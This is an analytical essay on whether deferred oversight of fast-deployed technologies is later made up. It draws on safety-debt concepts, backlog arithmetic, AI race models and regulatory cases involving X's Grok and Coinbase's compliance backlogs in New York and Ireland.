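# Oversight Put Off During Rapid AI Deployment: Whether It Is Made Up Later

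## What is a deferred oversight obligation, and what counts as repaying it?

Someone is usually supposed to test a new technology before release, monitor it in use, review doubtful cases and enforce the rules. An *oversight obligation* is any such check that a law, a regulator's order, a public promise or a safety claim requires of a technology or its maker. When a technology spreads fast, its makers and regulators often go ahead before the check is done, whether by plan, through neglect or with official permission. This is a *deferral*, and someone is usually expected to do the check later.

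One small example is Dronology, a university project that developed software for flying several drones at once in emergencies such as river rescues. One requirement was that drones always stay at least three metres apart. Early releases let several drones fly together, but reliable collision avoidance was harder to build. The engineers were still prototyping and redesigning it when Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018) described the work in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*. Under the team's own rules, a release was safe to use only once they had built and rigorously tested every safety requirement tied to its features. To keep field tests going, they temporarily banned overlapping flight routes. This made a collision much less likely, but the team still could not rely on the drones to avoid each other.

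The same team handled another request differently. Rescuers wanted to launch drones from a boat, but a drone returning to its launch point might land in the water or on someone in the boat. The engineers allowed launches from the boat, had the drones land on the river bank, and left boat landings for later. Unlike with the multi-drone flights, the team did not defer an oversight obligation here, because it postponed the feature together with its safeguard.

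### Where obligations come from

Some obligations are set by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess a new feature's risks before deployment if the feature critically affects the platform's risk profile. X has built the AI tool Grok into its service in various ways since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. It covers whether X carried out and submitted that assessment before launch, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Opening an investigation does not establish that X failed to do so.

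A regulator's order is narrower, since it gives one named company a task. In September 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks, which the law requires of such sites generally. It added £30,000 because the provider had not answered a legally binding information request. Though the second fine is small, the duty to answer matters a good deal because without that information a regulator cannot tell how much work a company has left undone.

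Companies also make public commitments that no statute requires, such as promising that outside experts will test each new product before launch. If the tests do not happen, often nobody can compel the company to have them done, though its reputation may suffer and a consumer authority in some countries may treat the promise as misleading.

Safety claims are the hardest obligations to see from outside. A maker that releases a product claiming it is safe under stated conditions needs evidence and has to keep that evidence current. Engineers in hazardous industries write the argument down as a *safety case*. Dronology's safety case included the claim that a human could safely take over a drone in flight. During a test, a new operator took control with the throttle pushed fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team then required drones to hover in place at hand-over but found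 no satisfactory way to achieve this. They relied on operator training instead, so the claim depends partly on a training manual until someone finds a sturdier solution.

A check can have several of these sources. The source matters mainly because it determines who can insist on the check and who can drop it.

### From software debt to safety debt

The habit of calling postponed work a debt comes from programming. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, described a program for managing short-term securities that a small team had developed from a prototype and rewritten many times. He wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if a prompt rewrite repays it, and every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. Unpaid debt could bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Cunningham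 still preferred some debt to the traditional method of settling every detail before programming began, which amounted to paying in full up front.

Some bloggers later took this as a licence to write bad code and tidy it up afterwards. Cunningham rejected that reading in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video. He had meant a team that writes the best code it can with a partial understanding of the problem, then reworks the program to reflect what it learns from seeing it in use. The team can repay the debt only if the first version was clean enough to rework. Similarly, a company that skips a review can go back and do it if it kept full records, but without them it may have nothing left to review.

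In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) at Google applied the idea of technical debt to systems that learn their behaviour from data. They found these systems fairly quick and cheap to deploy but expensive to maintain. Much of the debt lay in how the parts depended on each other and on the data, where a programmer reading the code would not find it. A change to one input could alter the importance of all the others. Other teams might be using a model's predictions without its owners' knowledge, so even improving the model could break something elsewhere. They warned that hidden debt "compounds silently" and that the usual repairs to code do not clear it. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

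Those unknown users are a small example of *entrenchment*, where people depend on a deployed technology so much that refusing or changing it becomes impractical. An owner who finds a fault in a model can switch it off if nobody else uses it, but once a dozen other systems rely on it, the owner has to consider how switching it off would affect all of them.

Up to this point, the debt mostly meant lost time and money for its owner. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser extended the idea to physical danger. They defined safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that get a working release out before it meets its safety requirements. On this definition, a hazard that nobody has noticed is not yet a debt. In their project, a throttle problem became a debt only after a crash, when the team wrote down a new requirement and carried on without meeting it. The definition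 also lets a team list and track its debt. Each development cycle in their method ends with a safety review led by a "Safety Master", who has final responsibility for safety-related release decisions. The role exists partly to keep deadlines from crowding out safety. The evidence that the method works is thin, since it comes from one project and from the people who ran it.

Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, applied the idea to *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They define AI safety debt as "the cost of closing the accumulated gaps" between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. The debt has three parts. The principal is what closing the gap would cost today. Interest is the extra cost that builds up while the gap stays open, for instance because more products come to depend on the unchecked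 system. Exposure is the probability and size of the harm that can occur in the meantime.

Exposure and principal can change independently. Dronology's ban on overlapping routes reduced the exposure but not the principal, because the team still had to build collision avoidance. A company can also steadily reduce its principal by completing missing checks while a surge of new users increases its exposure.

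Developers and their critics disagree about what a system "needs", so the developer's own claims are a firmer standard. *Safety debt* then means the cost of closing the gap between the safety measures a system has and those its safety claims require. The drawback is that a developer that claims very little also owes very little, however dangerous its product, unless a law or an order requires more.

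Wallich and Douglas want developers to keep a register of "debt cards" that connect each safety claim to its evidence and to the decisions that rely on it. They say this debt is harder to manage than technical debt in software, partly because closing some gaps may require solving open scientific problems. Their position paper argues for tracking the debt but does not measure how much any developer has.

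Other researchers have named more kinds of debt. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and counts 31 types of debt in AI systems, which it connects to six safety hazards and twelve security vulnerabilities. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) introduces "rule debt", which builds up when a company's decision rules, such as when to escalate an insurance claim, move out of its managed software and into informal instructions to an AI agent. Somebody eventually has to list those instructions, test them and reconcile them with each other. As the list of types grows, "debt" can come to mean any work that somebody wants done. A deferred oversight obligation is much narrower. It exists only when something required a check and a deployment went ahead without it.

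### How a deferral can end

Suppose a payments app has opened 40,000 accounts without the identity checks the law requires. The company may leave the accounts open and unchecked. Otherwise, the deferral can end in the following ways.

| Outcome | Definition | What it looks like at the payments app |
|---|---|---|
| Full repayment | The maker does the check, to the required standard, for everything already deployed as well as for what comes next | The company verifies all 40,000 customers and every new one |
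| Repayment in form only | The maker records the check as done, but the work fails when someone tests its quality | The company marks all 40,000 as verified, and an auditor finds that many of the documents do not match |
| New-systems-only repayment | The maker applies the check to later products or customers, while those already in place stay exempt | The company verifies new customers and leaves the 40,000 alone |
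| Cancellation | Someone withdraws, weakens or waives the obligation before the maker has met it | Legislators exempt small accounts, including these 40,000 |
| Reversal | Someone later cuts back oversight that had been built | The company verifies everybody, then dismisses the team two years later and stops checking |

Real cases are harder to classify. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined did add age checks to its site, which counts as full repayment if the checks meet the legal standard for every visitor. An age check at the entrance applies to returning visitors as well as new ones, so the site has no older group to exempt. A bank with a million old accounts, however, has to track down customers who may not want to hear from it.

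X's handling of illegal posts shows why faster review alone does not prove that a company has repaid an oversight obligation. Ofcom (2026) reported in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content flagged by users. X was reviewing the material faster, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively the company removed illegal content. Ofcom planned to review the information and keep talking to X, so it is too early to call this repayment in form only. Outsiders cannot tell how well a company decides cases from how quickly it closes them unless the decisions themselves are also tested.

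Legislators sometimes cancel a deferred check because it was useless, and then the public loses nothing. In other cases they cancel it because the industry has grown too large to confront. Either way, cancellation immediately removes the check from the backlog but leaves the public's exposure to risk unchanged.

### Where the comparison with a loan fails

A skipped check often has no equivalent of a lender, who knows how much is owed, holds a contract and sends reminders. A regulator comes closest, but it first has to discover the omission. When the obligation rests on a company's own safety claim, the company may hold the only record of it. The people who stand to lose most, such as bystanders under a drone's flight path, may not know that anyone had an obligation to them.

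Deferred oversight also differs from a loan in that repaying a loan with interest leaves the lender whole, whereas a late check, even a complete one, does not reverse harm already done. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* says that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised". The investigation covers manipulated sexually explicit images, among other content. If X did skip the assessment, it can still write one, and that might change how Grok works from then on. But the assessment would come too late to inform the launch decision, which was its purpose, and it would not undo the spread of any image.

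Programmers have also objected that a loan is too predictable a comparison. InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014) describes an alternative that Steve Freeman published in 2010 and credited to Chris Matts. Someone who sells a call option receives a fee immediately and must supply an asset at a fixed price if the buyer ever asks for it. If the buyer never asks, the fee is pure profit. If the buyer asks after the price has soared, a seller who has not hedged can lose an enormous amount. Messy, untested code is similar, because a programmer who never has to touch it again comes out ahead.

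Skipping a check is often more like selling an option than taking on debt, since most unreviewed accounts are harmless and most untested features never fail badly. The option comparison also explains why skipping checks can look sensible for years. A company that has skipped many checks without serious consequences may conclude that its products are safe, when it has only been lucky so far. The debt comparison is better at keeping attention on work that somebody still has to do.

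Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, doubts the financial comparison for a different reason, which is that a team that neglects quality to save time stays ahead only briefly. He thinks the neglect starts to slow the team down within weeks rather than months. That holds where the team suffers from its own shortcuts, but a company that skips an oversight check may not be slowed down, since the harm can fall on strangers. It can carry on for far longer without noticing any ill effects.

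People also disagree about what counts as debt. An essay on LeadDev warns that "tech debt" is vague enough for engineers to justify fixing whatever annoys them and to deflect scrutiny from colleagues outside engineering. The same can happen in oversight. An agency may defend a pointless form because it wrote the form, and a manufacturer that calls a rule outdated may be right or may just want to be rid of it. To keep these motives from distorting the count, one can record each obligation as it stood when deployment went ahead. If people later decide that a check was never worth doing, the obligation should be counted as cancelled, perhaps justifiably, rather than repaid.

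### The arithmetic of a backlog

Many checks come in units such as accounts, alerts or complaints. The *backlog* is the stock of deferred checks still undone at a given time, and it follows a simple rule:

**next month's backlog = this month's backlog + new cases − cases properly cleared**

A hypothetical company has 100,000 cases waiting. Each month 10,000 more arrive and its staff clear 15,000, so the backlog shrinks by 5,000 a month and is gone in 20 months.

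Now suppose that half of the clearances are faulty. Staff properly review only 7,500 cases a month while 10,000 come in, so the true backlog grows by 2,500 a month. After 20 months, 150,000 cases still need a proper review, 50% more than when the clean-up began. But the manager in charge believes the job is finished, because staff have closed all 300,000 cases received and the company's records show none waiting.

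With these numbers, the backlog shrinks only if the company gets fewer than one clearance in three wrong. At exactly one third, its staff properly clear 10,000 cases a month and the backlog stays the same size. At an error rate of 10 per cent, clearing the backlog takes 29 months instead of 20. A report that gives only the number of closed cases therefore omits the error rate, which determines whether the backlog is shrinking. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built up a backlog of this kind.

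Growth in arrivals has a similar effect even when every review is sound. If arrivals start at 10,000 a month and rise by 5 per cent each month, while clearances stay at 15,000, the backlog falls for nine months, to about 75,000, then climbs above 100,000 again by the seventeenth month. A manager checking the figures in month six would have seen steady progress.

The rule also gives a rough measure of exposure. In the version with no faults and no growth, the backlog falls evenly from 100,000 cases to zero over 20 months, an average of 50,000 cases, or about a million case-months of waiting. If each unreviewed case has a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm in any month, about a hundred harmful events will happen before the company finishes, even though it repays in full and on schedule. Doubling the staff at the start would prevent many of those events. Reviewing the riskiest cases first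 would too, although it wouldn't change the monthly totals.

The formula is of little help with a single large gap. Dronology's missing collision avoidance was one item on a list, and the team could not have used a monthly clearance rate to predict when it would be ready. Replacing a faulty system outright is also difficult, because the old one usually keeps changing. Willison (2026), in *My comment on There's No Limit to How Bad Code Can Get*, writes that when a company sets up a team to rewrite a failing program from scratch, the old program still runs the business and still needs changes, but its developers tend to put in as little effort as they can because they know it is being replaced. The company therefore takes on new debt while it is still repaying the old.

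Clearing the stock does not end the work either. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish debt, which accumulates as a stock, from the recurring cost of keeping AI agents within acceptable bounds. Some of that cost remains even when there is no debt. In month 21, the invented company has no backlog, but 10,000 new cases still arrive every month. If it hired temporary staff for the clean-up and now lets them go, leaving reviewers who can handle only 8,000 cases a month, it will have a new backlog of 24,000 within a year.

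## Why is oversight put off, and when is that reasonable?

Companies and regulators put off checks for ordinary reasons, such as a launch date or a staff shortage, but sometimes they also have a good argument for waiting. When few people use a technology yet, anyone writing a safety test for it has to guess what will go wrong. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, discusses the example of cars, which comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Croy adds that nobody then had a way to monitor such pollution, so nobody could have estimated what monitoring would cost.

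Deployment provides some of the missing information. OpenAI made this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), which favoured releasing a series of gradually stronger systems so that the public and governments would have time to adapt and the company could learn from each release, instead of having a single chance to get everything right. This information is valuable enough that companies may wait for someone else to produce it. In an economic model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), some firms hold back their own products to learn from a rival's experience.

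Waiting for a check also harms the people who would have benefited from the product in the meantime. They are harder to identify than the victims of an accident, and regulators hear from them less. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, uses this in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) to argue that, as a general rule, developers should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with any problems later. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, by contrast, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

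Thierer's rule depends on someone dealing with the problems later. It also suits some delays much better than others. A government that waits five years to write rules for an unfamiliar technology may well write better ones. But a payments app that opens accounts without identity checks learns almost nothing useful from the delay, because banks worked out how to check identities long ago.

### The Collingridge dilemma

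In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge described what became known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

Entrenchment makes a technology harder to change as other technologies grow up around it. It can constrain regulators too, as when US government reviewers approved cloud services partly because agencies already relied on them. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also blamed competition, which can lead rivals to concentrate on perfecting the established design and stop looking for alternatives. Collingridge found that large, expensive projects with long lead times were especially hard to correct,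 and his cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply. This gives some support to gradual release, because a company has more reason to try out a feature it can withdraw overnight than something it can't easily undo.

Croy doubts that the advice to keep a technology easy to correct is much use to decision-makers. Following it costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said was impossible at an early stage. Croy also thinks it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a problem is urgent, such as the search for a cure for AIDS. Few technologies are as unfamiliar as the car was in 1908. By 1990, engineers could forecast the effects of electric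 cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the first cars. A maker who claims not to know what a technology will do may therefore already know a fair amount.

### A test for deferral

The arguments on both sides fit into one comparison. Deferring a check is reasonable when:

**benefit of earlier release + value of what is learned > expected harm while the check is undone + growth in the later cost of doing it**

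Expected harm is the exposure over the period, and the growth in later cost is the interest on the safety debt.

A hypothetical company has built ten large battery stores for the electricity grid. It is supposed to test how fire spreads between the cells, which would take a year. Opening all ten sites immediately would bring in £10 million, which for simplicity is also the whole benefit to the public. The company would learn things worth another £2 million from a year of operation. Testing and refitting the stores once they are running would cost £3 million more than doing it beforehand. A serious fire would cause £400 million of damage.

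If the chance of such a fire during the year is 1 per cent, the expected harm is £4 million. The right-hand side is then £7 million, which is less than the £12 million on the left, so the company should open now. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected harm is £12 million and the right-hand side is £15 million, so the company should wait.

The answer changes at a risk of 2.25 per cent. But the company may be unable to tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one without the fire test, which is the check it wants to postpone. Until the test is done, the estimate comes from people who want to open.

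Opening a single site may be a good compromise. At the higher risk, one site brings in £1 million, and if the company learns three-quarters as much from it as from ten, that learning is worth another £1.5 million. In that case the company should go ahead, because the total benefit of £2.5 million exceeds the £1.2 million of expected harm plus £0.3 million of extra cost later. Gradual release works here because most of the learning comes from the first site, while the harm grows with the number of sites. It would not work if one site could burn down the whole town, or if the company would open the other nine regardless of what it learned.

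So far the company has counted everyone's losses. Now suppose the fire would destroy neighbouring homes and the owners could recover nothing from the company. At the 3 per cent risk, the company then weighs £12 million against £3 million and opens all ten sites, although it and the neighbours together would be better off if it waited. If it also expects the regulator to waive the test once the grid depends on the batteries, it can leave out the remaining £3 million as well.

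### When the company could not pay

Giving the neighbours a right to sue helps only up to the value of the company's assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 will treat it as $30,000. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with assets of $100 million decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose no more than those assets. If the battery company has £100 million, its expected bill for a 3 per cent risk of fire is £3 million instead of £12 million. It then compares £12 million with £6 million and opens.

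According to Shavell, such firms take up dangerous activities too often and take too little care in carrying them out. The lack of care is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, because a firm that can avoid liability by taking proper care has a stronger reason to take it.

Insurance does not solve the problem by itself. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others, so many people in that position will not buy it. If a government makes cover compulsory, the premium at least discourages activities that are not worth their risk. But if insurers cannot see how careful a firm is, the firm may take less care than before. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy. It might skip extra inspections or better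 staff training, since neither would change its premium. Requiring a minimum level of assets is a cruder remedy, because it also shuts out firms that could pay for the expected losses but not the largest possible accident.

Direct safety regulation does not depend on the firm's wealth in the same way. But Shavell assumes that the firm must take the required steps before it may start, and a deferral removes that condition. Firms with a dangerous product and little money have the strongest reason to seek a deferral, and lawsuits deter them least.

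### How a race lowers safety

Competition can push a company to skip a check it would willingly do if its rivals did it too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is high, capability matters much more to who finishes first than choosing a lower safety level does.

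A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

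In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all n teams have chosen the same s and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other hand, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting where the gain, s × e × ε/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives:

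**s = μ / (e × n)**

If the result is above 1, every team takes complete precautions.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With five teams, the safety level drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

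The risks teams take also depend on what they know about each other's capability. When each knows only its own, the weaker teams take the bigger risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could profitably overtake it by dropping its own precautions.

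With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams increases it in every case in the table, but can reduce it in one case outside the table, when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. This is because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals.

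The risk is lowest in every column when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. It is less clear whether teams should know only their own capability or everyone's. Knowing everyone's is safer at an enmity of e = 0.5, but with two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, it raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent.

The model shows that teams can choose a high risk of disaster even when they all fear one. Its percentages follow from its assumptions and are not estimates of the danger from any real AI project.

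### Objections and later models

One doubtful assumption is that the smallest lead guarantees victory, since research involves luck and a team that is slightly behind sometimes wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the weaker side a chance of winning and varied how much a small lead matters. In their model, public information about capabilities was safer than private information, except in races where a small lead is close to decisive. Rivals who discover they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the corner-cutting by rivals who discover they are close. The model also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter to everyone's safety.

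The 2013 model also has each team choose its safety level only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, full-speed racing is no longer an equilibrium and each firm holds back out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so two identical industries could behave quite differently depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

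Secrecy also has a different effect in this model. If firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to maintain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy can thus lower the risk when teams choose only once, but raise it when they can react to each other. Today's AI developers seem closer to the second situation, because they release new models every few months.

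Critics of the race picture also question whether safety and speed conflict. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for making AI behave as intended. That is plausible for faults that paying customers notice, but less reassuring about harm to other people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) instead rejects the idea that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

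*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind in the race. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The results suggest that attitudes to risk alone do not explain unsafe choices. However, the stakes in a laboratory game are much lower than those a real company faces, and players do not have to answer to a regulator.

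Some firms might keep racing to build human-level AI even if achieving it had a negative expected value for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, identifies a critical number of competitors beyond which this happens. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. As UChicago Harris (2026) describes the results, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too.

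Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects less from one company acting alone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan compares three racing AI laboratories with three that follow a common limit on the share of computing power they use to make models more capable. The racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while those under the limit take 69 months. These times are illustrative, as is Gan's starting assumption that racing carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The common limit reduces that risk to 4.1 per cent. Requiring every laboratory to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, while still allowing them to race, would reduce it only to 53.6 per cent.

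The extra months are valuable in Gan's model because safety knowledge builds up and protects every later system. The same delay can do harm, since a dangerous system already in use stays dangerous while its developers wait. If safety research made no progress in the meantime, going slower would only prolong the danger.

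## Did fast-growing financial companies carry out the checks they had skipped?

Financial companies have to find out who their customers are and why they want an account, which makes it harder for criminals to hide behind false names. They also have to monitor transactions, usually with software that flags suspicious-looking payments for a trained person to review. If the reviewer still suspects money laundering or another crime, the company has to report it promptly to give the authorities the best chance of acting on it.

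Financial regulators sometimes publish exact counts of the checks a company missed, which makes finance a good industry for studying whether skipped checks are carried out later. But those counts come from companies that got into trouble. Companies that escaped notice rarely appear in the records, whether or not they had caught up, so these cases cannot show how often companies across the industry carry out the checks they skipped.

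### Coinbase in New York

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase received its New York licences in January 2017. It had known about some weaknesses in its customer checks and transaction monitoring since at least 2018, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order*, which the company agreed to in January 2023. The Department examined Coinbase in 2020 and found serious deficiencies. The file on an ordinary customer had often held little more than a copy of a photo ID. Coinbase hired a consultant, as the Department required, and began fixing the problems.

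Coinbase's business then grew much faster than its compliance staff. In May 2021, 15 times as many customers signed up as in January 2020, and by November monthly transactions were 25 times their January 2020 level. At the end of 2021, it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old, and 14,000 customers were waiting for the closer examination that higher-risk customers are supposed to get.

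Coinbase told the Department it could clear the alerts by the end of February 2022. It hired more than a thousand outside contractors to "burn through" them, and in April it reported that it had resolved the backlog.

By March, however, Coinbase's quality reviewers had found serious problems in some of the contractors' work. The company had not designed its training for so many people or properly tracked who attended, and at first it had no system for auditing the contractors' own quality control. In May it brought in an audit firm to check three contractors, who together had cleared about 73,000 alerts. More than half of the alerts the auditors sampled failed. One contractor's failure rate was 96 per cent in a sample of 186 alerts of one type, and another's was 73 per cent for one type.

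Coinbase decided to re-review all of the roughly 52,000 alerts that those two contractors had cleared. The Department does not mention a second review of the roughly 21,000 that the third contractor had handled. It also says that Coinbase did not report the problem to the Department until July, although the company had been under a formal agreement with the Department since February.

In April 2022, Coinbase was therefore making up the skipped checks in form only. A review that failed the quality check did not necessarily miss a crime, since poor documentation might also be enough to fail. But the backlog formula subtracts only properly cleared cases, so if the auditors' sample was representative, at least 36,500 alerts that Coinbase had counted as finished still needed a proper review.

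By January 2023 Coinbase had completed a first-level re-review of the alerts and introduced a new risk-rating system for all new accounts. It had also promised to update its information on retail customers who had joined before September 2021, but that work was unfinished, and Coinbase had not restricted all of the old accounts in the meantime. It could not give the Department meaningful data on how it had identified and reported suspicious activity in 2018 and 2019 because it had not kept adequate records.

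Because of the delays, Coinbase was slow to notice suspicious activity. It could have learned from public sources that one customer had faced criminal charges in the 1990s over child sexual abuse material, but it did not. The customer made suspicious transactions for more than two years before Coinbase noticed, reported them and closed the accounts. The Department also found signs of possible money laundering and drug trafficking in activity that Coinbase had initially missed because of the backlog.

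Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance within two years. It could count the fees of an independent monitor, whom the Department had selected in 2022, towards the second sum. The order extended the monitor's work by 12 months and allowed the Department to extend it again. At the end, the monitor had to give the Department a final report listing any fixes still needed. Without that report, outsiders cannot tell whether the monitorship ended because Coinbase had finished the work or because the Department accepted less. In its annual report for 2023, Coinbase still described the compliance spending as a commitment to meet by the end of 2024.

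According to Courthouse News, Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, told reporters that the company had taken substantial measures to fix the shortcomings and believed it was investing more in compliance than any other crypto exchange. Rabenn (2024), who built Coinbase's financial crimes legal group, called the company's programme the "industry gold standard" in written testimony to the US House of Representatives in February 2024. At that time, Coinbase staff were still reviewing transactions from 2021 and 2022 that its monitoring software had failed to check properly.

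### Coinbase Europe

Coinbase Europe, an Irish subsidiary, relied on its American sister company, Coinbase Inc., to monitor its customers' transactions. Five of the monitoring software's 21 rules compared the addresses in a transaction with lists of addresses linked to high-risk activity, but configuration errors stopped these five from working fully. As a result, Coinbase Europe did not properly monitor 30.4 million transactions between April 2021 and April 2022, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025). They were worth about €176 billion and made up 31 per cent of the subsidiary's transactions over that period.

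Coinbase said it had made three coding errors and fixed them within two to three weeks of detecting them (Insurance Journal, *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures*, 2025). In a blog post on the case, it said it then re-reviewed all the affected transactions (summarised in The Block, *Central Bank of Ireland fines Coinbase Europe $25 million*, 2025).

The Central Bank's dates bear this out. Coinbase Inc. found the first error on 24 August 2021 and corrected it by 8 September. It found the other two on 8 April 2022 and corrected them by 29 April. But the corrections applied only to new transactions, and the company took almost three more years to finish going back over the old ones:

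| Step | When Coinbase finished it |
|---|---|
| Correct the software for new transactions | 29 April 2022 |
| Run the old transactions through the corrected rules, leaving 184,790 to review | 30 August 2022 |
| Begin reviewing them | May 2023 |
| Review 93 per cent | 31 March 2024 |
| Review 99 per cent | 31 December 2024 |
| Review the last 1,661 | 19 March 2025 |

Rerunning the rules took longer than planned because the Coinbase group prioritized other regulatory issues at Coinbase Inc. in June 2022. The Central Bank does not name those issues, but that summer the company was dealing with the New York monitor and the contractors' faulty reviews. It was then about nine months before anyone began reviewing the flagged transactions. A company with several backlogs may first clear the one a regulator is watching most closely, and the Irish regulator did not yet know about this one.

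While applying for registration in Ireland, Coinbase Europe had told the Central Bank about a different backlog, made up of ordinary alerts from the surge in business. Its assurances about clearing that backlog were relevant to the Central Bank's decision to register it in December 2022. Coinbase Inc. had not yet told its Irish sister company about the monitoring failure. Senior managers in Ireland understood by May 2023 that there was a problem, and in an internal discussion that month staff worried that the Central Bank might have a "material negative reaction" to a slow timetable. But the managers did not tell the Central Bank or their own board.

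Coinbase Europe finished the ordinary backlog in September 2023. The following month, its board was told that this would reassure the Central Bank of Ireland, in an update that did not mention the 30 million transactions. The Central Bank learned of them on 21 November 2023. It treated the delay as an aggravating factor when it fined the company €21.5 million, after a settlement discount. The Central Bank says the Irish High Court has since confirmed the sanctions.

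By March 2025 Coinbase had reviewed every flagged transaction, so it appears to have completed all the checks it had skipped, although very late. The Central Bank does not describe an outside test of these reviews like the one that exposed the contractors in New York. It also was not due to supervise the business for much longer, because Coinbase planned to move it to a group company in Luxembourg under new European rules and its Irish registration was due to lapse at the end of 2025.

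### What a late report is still worth

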